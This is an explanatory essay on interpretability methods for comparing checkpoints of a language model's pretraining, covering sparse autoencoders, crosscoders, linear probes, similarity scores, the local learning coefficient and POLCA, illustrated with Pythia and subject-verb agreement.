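# Crosscoders for comparing the checkpoints of a language model's pretraining

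## What there is to compare between two checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training. The network starts with random weights and works through a very large body of text. After each batch, an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Developers save copies of the weights during this process, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working model, so anyone with the file for step 1,000 can run it, test it and look inside it, as they could with the final model.

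Two checkpoints from the same training run share an architecture and all training up to the earlier checkpoint. Any difference between them comes from the training steps in between, which makes the comparison unusually free of confounders. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a difference.

### Pythia, and the keys to the cabinet

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released the *Pythia* suite in response to the complaint that most research on how language models change during training relied on models or checkpoints that outsiders could not get. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile (a public collection of mostly English text) and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. For each dataset, all sizes were trained on the text in the same order. Each of the 16 models has 154 public checkpoints: step 0 (the random starting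 point), steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so a full run covers just under 300 billion.

Some papers label these checkpoints by step and others by number of training tokens. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. At about two million tokens per step, those are steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000.

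Researchers who study these checkpoints often track one small skill, subject-verb agreement. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) gives the example that English requires "the cat leaps" and rules out "the cat leap". Language models learn such simple cases fairly easily. Sentences with another noun between the subject and verb are more interesting. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with the plural "keys", although the singular "cabinet" is nearer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls the intervening noun an attractor. People also make agreement errors when there is an attractor. Given the opening "the key to the cabinets", speakers often continue with "are", an effect that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) traces to experiments by Bock and Miller in 1991.

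To test a model on this, the experimenter feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". Random guessing would score 50%. When Linzen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a pre-transformer language model in 2016, it erred on only 6.78% of sentences overall. But with four attractors between the subject and the verb, it did much worse than chance, roughly as it would have if it had copied the number of the nearest noun.

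Experimenters usually build the sentences as minimal pairs, identical except in one respect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M, using pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Any difference in what the model computes for the two sentences must then come from the subject's number.

Bayazit and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on 3,577 agreement items from BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs. Accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. A smaller bend in the curve at 1 billion tokens was a hint that the model learns agreement with irregular plurals ("the octopi have") before agreement across a distracting clause. Only six of the 154 checkpoints cover this rise, counting both ends, and 141 come later, when accuracy barely changes.

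The model may still be changing internally in those 141. In OLMo-1B, another open model, the same team found that accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while the model's internal activity kept shifting until 3 trillion. An accuracy curve can show when a model acquires a skill, but not how the model implements it or how that implementation later changes.

### The idea of a diff

To approve an update to a million lines of code, a programmer might read only the fifty lines that a "diff" program marks as changed, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. Model diffing attempts to do the same with neural networks, comparing the insides of two models to describe what changed between them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group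 led by Chris Olah, which set it out in 2018. The team hoped to make safety review easier by concentrating on how a model differs from one already in use.

Comparing checkpoints was an early proposed use of model diffing. In a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger suggested using it to track how a model evolves over training, in a form that an overseer could inspect. Most later work focused on fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into, say, a chat assistant. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* even defines model diffing as the study of changes made during fine-tuning, which LessWrong's *model diffing* page lists as a narrower sense of the term.

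There are good reasons to prefer comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Companies deploy fine-tuned models, and the diff may be short because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and seems to leave most of a model's internal structure unchanged. Pretraining, by contrast, starts from random weights, so a diff between an early checkpoint and a late one may cover nearly everything the model has learned.

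The analogy with software breaks down because a network isn't already divided into units like lines of code, which a diff program can match as text. It consists of weights, a billion of them in Pythia-1B, and practically all of them change a little at every training step. Researchers have to find units to compare before they can list which ones changed.

### Activations and superposition

Researchers usually compare activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) that each layer computes as the model processes a token and that later layers build on. Pythia-160M has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096. Studies of checkpoints tend to use a middle layer. Bayazit and colleagues explain that earlier layers are tied more closely to the input and later ones to the output, while the middle layers seem to hold the more abstract information about language.

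Most of the numbers in the vector stand for more than one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents each concept, such as "this noun is plural", as a direction in the space of activations, and uses more directions than the space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to check by hand. In one experiment, a network was trained to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It also kept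 the others when each concept was active only rarely, by letting the directions overlap.

If a network represents five concepts as arrows spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart. The cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so switching on one concept looks like switching on each neighbour at 31% strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. A network can filter out a weak false signal with a threshold, and if concepts seldom occur together, the false signals seldom add up. Directions can overlap much less in larger spaces. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 in size, so many more than 768 concepts can fit with little interference.

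Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is made of such directions or whether they are just a useful description. The literature tends to use "feature" both for what the model represents and for a researcher's estimate of it. Because this difference matters later, "concept" here means something the model itself represents, and "feature" means an entry in a dictionary learned from the model's activations.

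### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the common way to learn such a dictionary. It is a small separate network whose job is to rebuild a model's activation from a few ingredients. Call the activation $\mathbf{x}$. In the form that Bayazit and colleagues give, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder computes

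$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $\mathbf{f}$ has one number per feature, saying how strongly that feature is active on this token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder vector, the direction it contributes. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is therefore a sum of decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

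$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|_2 .$$

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each token with few features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vector because training could otherwise shrink every $f_i$, lengthen the decoder vectors to match, and get the same reconstruction with almost no activity penalty.

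Because superposition implies more concepts than dimensions, the dictionary usually has more features than the vector it rebuilds has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for a layer of 512 neurons. Training doesn't specify which concepts to find, so a person or another language model labels each feature afterwards by reading the passages on which it is most active.

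Three numbers recur in judging whether a dictionary is any good. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in the activations survives the reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026), which tests autoencoders on Pythia-160M among other models, computes it over a sample of tokens $k$, with $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average activation, as

$$1 - \frac{\sum_k \|\mathbf{x}_k - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k\|^2}{\sum_k \|\mathbf{x}_k - \boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2}.$$

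A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines L0 as the average number of features active per input, so a lower L0 means sparser activations. The dictionaries that Bayazit and colleagues trained for Pythia-1B averaged between 88 and 215 active features per token, out of 16,384.

Added loss measures how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when reconstructions replace the real activations partway through the model and the later layers run on them. If the loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 with the reconstructions, the added loss is 0.2. Many papers instead report "loss recovered", which can make the same dictionary sound much better because it compares that increase with the increase from setting the activations to zero. If zeroing them raises the loss to 8.0, the dictionary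 in this example has recovered 96%.

Added loss needs careful interpretation when the models are checkpoints. Bayazit and colleagues report an added loss of 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at the end of training for one dictionary covering three stages of Pythia-1B. They attribute the low early figures to the high loss that a barely trained model already has, so the 0.03 doesn't show that the dictionary captured the early model especially well. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient, because small improvements in it do not necessarily make the features more useful to someone interpreting the model.

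### Why two dictionaries do not line up

When each checkpoint has its own dictionary, comparing the two dictionaries entry by entry doesn't show what changed, because the entries have no common numbering. For example, feature 4,012 might respond to plural nouns at step 1,000 and to closing brackets at step 2,000.

Swapping two rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, along with the matching entries of $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, doesn't change the reconstruction or the loss. A dictionary of $n$ features therefore has $n!$ equally good orderings, and its random initialization determines which one training produces.

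Sorting the entries would not fully solve this, because their contents also vary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report a case in which two autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, find that the features that recur carry most of the useful signal. The model also changes between checkpoints, so an unmatched feature might reflect a change in the model or only a difference between the dictionaries. One response is to train separate dictionaries and match their entries afterwards. Another is to train a single dictionary on all the checkpoints at once, as a crosscoder does.

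### Three questions about a pair of checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues sort features into those that emerge, persist or disappear. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, who follow Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B through 32 of their checkpoints, look for features that emerge, rotate or degenerate. Between them they ask three things of an earlier and a later checkpoint:

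1. What appeared?
2. What vanished?
3. What stayed, but changed its direction or its use?

Third, and easiest to overlook, a concept can respond to the same tokens at both checkpoints while the model stores it along a different direction in each. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nearly all the features shared by the base and fine-tuned models pointed the same way in both, but for a few thousand the two directions were barely related or even opposed. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate in depth.

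A model's use of a concept can also change well after the concept first appears in its activations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on simple agreement sentences. By step 512, a small classifier could read the subject's number from the model's activations almost perfectly, but the model's own choice between the singular and plural verb was still at chance. A list of the concepts the model represented at that step would therefore already have included number.

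## The case for probes with a named target and for measures without labels

The small classifier that read subject number from Pythia-6.9B at step 512 is called a linear probe, and it needs no dictionary. A researcher names a property in advance, runs the checkpoint on sentences labelled for that property, and fits a logistic regression to the activations. For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the estimated probability that the subject is plural is

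$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Fitting means choosing the vector $\mathbf{w}$ and the number $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_k \big[\,y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big] + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and the last term discourages large weights. The vector $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction in activation space, much like a feature's decoder vector, except that a person chose its meaning before fitting it.

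Probes need little data and compute. The agreement test in *Learning to Read Out* uses only 320 prompts, made by combining the singular and plural forms of 20 nouns with eight phrases such as "to the cabinet", and a laptop can fit a probe to that many activations. Because the experimenter already has the right answers, accuracy on held-out sentences measures a probe's error directly, and nobody has to work out afterwards what the probe's direction stands for. The sentences have to be held out because an activation in Pythia-6.9B has thousands of numbers, enough for a probe to fit almost any labelling of 320 examples.

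### Refitting a probe or freezing it

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes a frozen probe, fitted once and applied unchanged across checkpoints, from one refitted at each checkpoint. The refitted probe tests whether any direction carries the property at that checkpoint, while the frozen probe tests whether the original direction still does. If only the refitted probe succeeds, the model still represents the property, but along a different direction. Using both probes can therefore detect this change, the kind that is easiest to overlook, for one named property.

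How long a frozen probe keeps working seems to vary a great deal. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift), fitted to paired activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases, so the information was still there. Rotation alone recovered only about half of what the probes had lost.

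Other probes have lasted much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained a probe at step 400,000 of the open model Apertus-8B to predict benchmark performance. On the final checkpoint, more than two million steps later, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.74, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred between pretrained models and their post-trained versions with little loss, at least at the positions of the text itself. Because probes vary in how long they last, a frozen probe needs regular checking against a refitted one, which requires keeping the labelled sentences.

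### Controls

A probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, and there are standard controls for several of them. The most useful control for studying pretraining is to probe the model at step 0, before it has learned anything. Random weights still pass along a lot of information about the input. For example, *Learning to Read Out* tests a probe on prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where it must classify the recipient as the first or second name. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was already 92.8% accurate at initialization, so high accuracy later in training is little evidence of learning.

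Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a similar contrast in how Pythia-1B handles nested brackets. A probe for the current nesting depth explained 86% of the variance in depth at initialization. For the distance back to the latest unclosed bracket, the variance explained rose from 3% to 68% during training, so only this second result shows something the model had to learn.

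Shuffling the labels checks whether the probe could have succeeded with meaningless targets. *Learning to Read Out* did this on its agreement, recipient and number-comparison tasks, and the probes with shuffled labels stayed below 56%. The paper also fitted probes to counts of the prompt's tokens and to random numbers, and both stayed near chance on simple agreement. It put all sentences with the same noun in either the training set or the test set, so a probe couldn't pass by memorising that "keys" is plural.

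### What the model encodes and what it outputs

The main experiment in *Learning to Read Out* compares what a probe can find with what the model outputs. The model's last step multiplies its final activation $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix called the readout, which has one row $\mathbf{w}_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. The product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}_v$ is that token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. So the model prefers "are" to "is" when

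$$\mathbf{h}\cdot(\mathbf{w}_{\text{are}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{is}}) > 0 .$$

A wrong answer can occur either because $\mathbf{h}$ doesn't contain the subject's number or because it contains the number along a direction in which the two rows don't yet differ. The paper calls a property available when a probe can decode it from $\mathbf{h}$, and natively expressed when the model's own readout prefers the right answer. It also swaps readouts, keeping $\mathbf{h}$ from one checkpoint and taking the rows from another. If a later readout gets the right answer from an early activation, the error came from the early readout.

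The table gives accuracies for the types of agreement sentence where the probe starts close to chance. The column for swapped readouts shows the best result from other intermediate checkpoints, chosen on half the sentences and scored on the rest.

| Model and sentence type | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 512 | Best swapped readout, step 512 | Model's own choice, step 2,000 |
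|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, simple | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, wider range of nouns and verbs | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, simple | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| Pythia-1B, wider range of nouns and verbs | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |
| Pythia-1B, relative clause ("The author that admires the senators") | 56% | 100% | 22% | 39% | 55% |

At step 512, none of the swapped readouts got above chance either. The probe's lead may be short, because Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and by step 1,000 the model's own accuracy had risen on all but the relative clauses. The probe had no lead on the choice between "himself" and "herself", where it and the model improved together.

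The swaps are weaker evidence that a slow readout is the cause. Using the step-1,000 readout on step-256 activations from Pythia-1B lowered next-token loss by an average of 1.50 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) on Wikipedia text in nine languages, but only 2.3% of the tokens were English. On English, which makes up nearly all of Pythia's training data, the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats, and the best available readout lowered it by only 0.05 nats.

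A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained 31-million-parameter models from the same starting weights on the same 10 billion tokens, with the readout's learning rate set to a quarter of the usual value, the usual value, or four times that. The probe's target was the next token's frequency, divided into four classes, rather than subject number. At steps 256 and 512, lower readout learning rates gave larger gaps between probe and output. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the run with the lowest rate and by step 1,024 in the other two. A sparse dictionary fitted to the readout weights gave the same ordering of the runs. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so the readout's learning rate changed when the models could express what they encoded but had little effect on their final performance. There was only one run per setting, though, and the readout holds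 about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that when a probe is right and the model is wrong, the readout has not necessarily thrown information away. Suppose the correct class is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of −2 or −1, depending on which class is correct. The model always chooses class 0, but the score for class 1 always identifies the correct answer. On 193 errors by the final Pythia-1.4B, they compared a classifier trained on the last activation with one trained on the scores of the candidate answers, and found no detectable advantage for the activation.

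Their work also shows that a probe's direction can help change a model. The task was to recall which of six items went with a given name. At the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, pushing activations towards the answer decoded by the probe raised accuracy from 32% to 75%. At step 8,000, the same procedure slightly lowered accuracy.

### Scoring similarity

Probes require choosing the property first. Other methods take two checkpoints and some ordinary text, and return a number for how much the model changed.

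The simplest measure without labels is activation cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two checkpoints' activations on the same token, averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means that every activation points in the same direction in both checkpoints. Cosine similarity also works on weights. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, applied it to the weight changes between successive Pythia checkpoints and found that biases and normalization parameters keep moving in a more predictable direction than the large weight matrices do.

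Cosine similarity has an obvious weakness, which is that it falls if the model merely rotates its activations and keeps all their information. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids this. Stack the activations of the two checkpoints as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, with one row per token, and subtract each column's average. The linear version, as *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives it, is

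$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. For each checkpoint, make a table of the dot products between every pair of tokens, then take the cosine between the two tables. Rotating all the activations leaves those dot products alone, and stretching them all equally cancels out, so neither affects the score.

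A toy example shows that these scores can fail to distinguish the loss of one feature from the loss of another. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second is +1 for past tense and −1 for present. There are four tokens, one for each combination. If the later checkpoint has lost tense, $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,0)$. The cosine between the old and new activations is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, for every token. For CKA, the numerator is 16 and the denominator is $4\sqrt{2}\times 4$, which also gives about 0.71. Both scores would be the same if the checkpoint had lost grammatical number instead.

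| What changed | Mean cosine | CKA | Refitted probe for number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost tense | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |
| The model lost number | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% |
| All activations rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1.00 | 100% |

Both scores are also symmetric, so they would still be 0.71 if the checkpoints were in reverse order and the model gained tense instead of losing it.

Different measures can give different times for when a model settles, because each ignores different changes. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) used CKA to compare Pythia with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of training, the two were about as similar as Pythia was to its own final state. Measures of the overall shape of the activations didn't stabilise until about 25% of training. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared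 checkpoints of three small Pythia models through dictionaries built from their activations. By that measure, only the first two layers settled during the last third of training.

These measures are still useful for exploration because they need no labels and no guess about what the model is learning. A researcher can run them on every checkpoint and look more closely where the score changes. *Logic Before Language* (2026), for instance, applied CKA to the layers within one model and found that many pairs of layers were similar early in training and that distinct blocks of layers formed later.

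A label-free signal might give early warning of visible changes. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, uses a network's activations to compute when they first become spread out enough to divide into clusters. In a small network learning modular arithmetic, this signal changed about 8,400 steps before test accuracy did. But the delay ranged from almost nothing to thousands of steps across settings. Yang's language-model experiment tracked a sparse autoencoder as it trained on a fixed Pythia-160M, so it doesn't show that the signal works on Pythia's own checkpoints.

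### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It is a property of the weights, not the activations. Roughly, it measures how tightly the training data constrain the weights near their current values.

Imagine a model with two weights, $u$ and $v$. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$, the settings with loss below a small threshold $\epsilon$ form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount costs nothing. The low-loss settings then form a strip whose area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, which shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ falls. The LLC is the exponent, so it is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. In general, the volume of low-loss settings near the weights $w^*$ behaves like

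$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log(1/\epsilon)\big)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \epsilon \to 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity with a smaller effect. If the data fix all $d$ weights of a model, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Every free direction lowers it.

Nobody can measure this volume directly for a large network, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. In the form that Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use, the estimate is

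$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell_n(w) - \ell_n(w^*)\,\big],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The sampler starts from the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss, a pull back towards $w^*$ and some random noise. If many directions are free, the noise can push the weights along them without raising the loss much, and the estimate is low. With $n\beta$ set to 30, for example, a checkpoint with a loss of 3.0 and an average sampled loss of 3.5 has an estimated LLC of 15.

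A rise in the LLC during training means that the data constrain more of the weights, which the theory treats as a more complex solution, and a fall means that they constrain fewer. Hoogland and colleagues use plateaus, where the curve briefly stops rising or falling, as boundaries between stages of development. They found five stages in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and longer common sequences in the second. During the third and fourth, it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. The best argument for the method is that it found these stages without using any information about the skills. Other random seeds gave similar stages.

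The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in the middle of training hasn't reached. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates by using a strong enough pull towards $w^*$. The estimates take modest compute for small models. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports about one hour on a TPU, Google's AI chip, for a whole training run.

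The estimate is harder to make for larger models. Ji and colleagues found that, in Pythia-1B, the standard sampler moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer samples the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. A pull towards the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this mostly determines the estimate. Ji and colleagues instead perturbed one component at a time, kept only perturbations that preserved the predictions, and calculated most of the estimate from the curvature of the loss. They did this for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at all 154 checkpoints.

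The results are encouraging but mixed. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature tracked changes in how much removing that component affected bracket prediction, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since it was still 0.50 when each component's removal effect was replaced with the median across all components. A version closer to the LLC itself, which counts constrained directions, was generally more specific to each component, but its correlation with the removal effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components that carry out the bracket task. So far, the method is better at showing that a billion-parameter model is changing than at finding the parts responsible for a skill.

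### Grouping examples by how their loss fell

POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) falls between the two approaches because it finds groups of examples without labels, and people then name the groups. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) present the method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They start from the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide many sudden improvements, each affecting a few examples at a different time.

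For each example $x$, POLCA divides the change in loss between two checkpoints among directions $b$ in the space of weights. Leaving out a correction for curvature, the share of one direction is

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\;\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle ,$$

or the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance that the weights $\theta$ moved along $b$. With a slope of −2 and a movement of 0.1, that direction accounts for a fall of 0.2 in the loss on $x$. The directions are those in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. Adding up the shares over training gives a separate curve for each example and direction, and a clustering algorithm groups examples with similar curves.

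Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested this on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer from one another but did not isolate carrying. In the best cluster, only 51% of the examples involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. About 36% of POLCA's clusters improved suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves did.

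They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One cluster contained cases where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. To label a cluster, they had a program list its most common parts of speech, and a person then refined the label by reading the ten most typical examples.

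This is more informative than a single score, but a cluster only shows which predictions improved together, and researchers still have to interpret the concept behind the improvement. The method also discards many examples, on average more than half the tokens for each direction in the English experiment. It needs frequent checkpoints too. The addition experiment measured the loss every 20 steps, and Pythia's public checkpoints are much further apart for most of training. The curvature calculation also takes a lot of compute for large models, although Kangaslahti and colleagues think that directions that are easier to compute would work nearly as well.

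### What nobody named, and what has no name

The probe experiments tracked subject number, gift recipients, bracket depth and remembered pairs because researchers had thought to test for them. If the same stretch of training had also given Pythia a new way to track who is speaking in a dialogue, there would have been no probe for it. Researchers could add more probes, but only for properties they had already thought of.

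Label-free scores have the opposite problem. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which uses CKA to compare language models, notes that a high score doesn't identify which features the models share. Ji and colleagues similarly say that the LLC cannot by itself show what computation lies behind a change. In the small language model with five stages, for example, the LLC curve clearly marked off the fifth stage, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for what had changed. When *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) later listed the stages, it matched the first four to particular skills or attention heads, but for the fifth it noted only that the main changes "were not determined".

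## The case for one dictionary shared by all checkpoints

A sparse dictionary can show changes between checkpoints that nobody specified in advance, provided its entries have the same numbering at every checkpoint. The crosscoder ensures this by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints' activations at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it to follow features through a model's layers and across models. With a shared dictionary, feature 4,012 is the same entry at every checkpoint, though some checkpoints may express it more strongly than others.

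### From text to features

The procedure starts by running the same text through every checkpoint and recording the activation at one layer for each token. Checkpoints of one run share a tokenizer, so the tokens line up exactly. A comment under *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes the next step simply as joining the activations end to end and training a sparse autoencoder on the result. With 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, each token has 32 vectors of 768 numbers, or 24,576 numbers. Ge and colleagues did this for 800 million tokens of SlimPajama, a public text collection.

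The activations then need rescaling. If one checkpoint's activations are twice as long as another's, the same proportional error counts four times as much in a squared loss, and the dictionary would mostly serve the checkpoint with the long activations. So each checkpoint gets its own constant. If $\mathbf{a}^c$ is the raw activation at checkpoint $c$ and $d$ is the number of dimensions,

$$\mathbf{x}^c = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{a}^c\|_2}\;\mathbf{a}^c ,$$

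which makes the average length $\sqrt{d}$ everywhere, or about 27.7 for Pythia-160M. The April instalment of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) adopted this target for ordinary autoencoders so that a given sparsity setting would mean the same thing for models of different sizes.

Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds up what the encoders produce and applies ReLU to the total:

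$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,\mathbf{x}^c + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

This is the step that ties the checkpoints together. For each token, a feature has a single activation $f_i$, however many checkpoints there are. Every checkpoint then has its own decoder, which turns the shared list back into that checkpoint's activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^c = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{c} + \sum_i f_i\,W_{\text{dec},i}^{c} ,$$

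where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$.

Training minimises the total reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c} \|\mathbf{x}^c - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^c\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{c} \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c}\|_2 .$$

With one checkpoint, all of this reduces to the sparse autoencoder.

Suppose a feature fires on plural nouns, and the model at step 64 doesn't yet represent plurals. Whenever the feature fires, its step-64 decoder vector adds something to the reconstruction that isn't in the activation, which increases the error. The vector's length also adds to the penalty. Training can reduce both by shrinking the vector towards zero, while the decoder vectors for later checkpoints stay long because they reduce the error there. The decoder norm can therefore measure the feature's strength at each checkpoint.

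### What counts as the same feature

In a crosscoder, two checkpoints share a feature if something in each of them varies with the same activation $f_i$, token by token, even if the two decoder vectors point in completely different directions. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, which fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and treated a feature as the same only where its direction stayed the same. That stricter definition would suit pretraining badly, because it would count a concept that changed direction as one feature vanishing and another appearing.

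The shared activation also helps each numbered feature keep the same meaning across checkpoints. If feature 4,012 stood for plural nouns at step 1,000 and for closing brackets at step 2,000, it would have to fire on both kinds of token, and at step 1,000 it would add the plural direction to every closing bracket. Ge and colleagues argue that the resulting errors strongly discourage merging unrelated concepts during training. They also argue that splitting one concept among several features wastes space in the dictionary, though they observed some temporal splitting.

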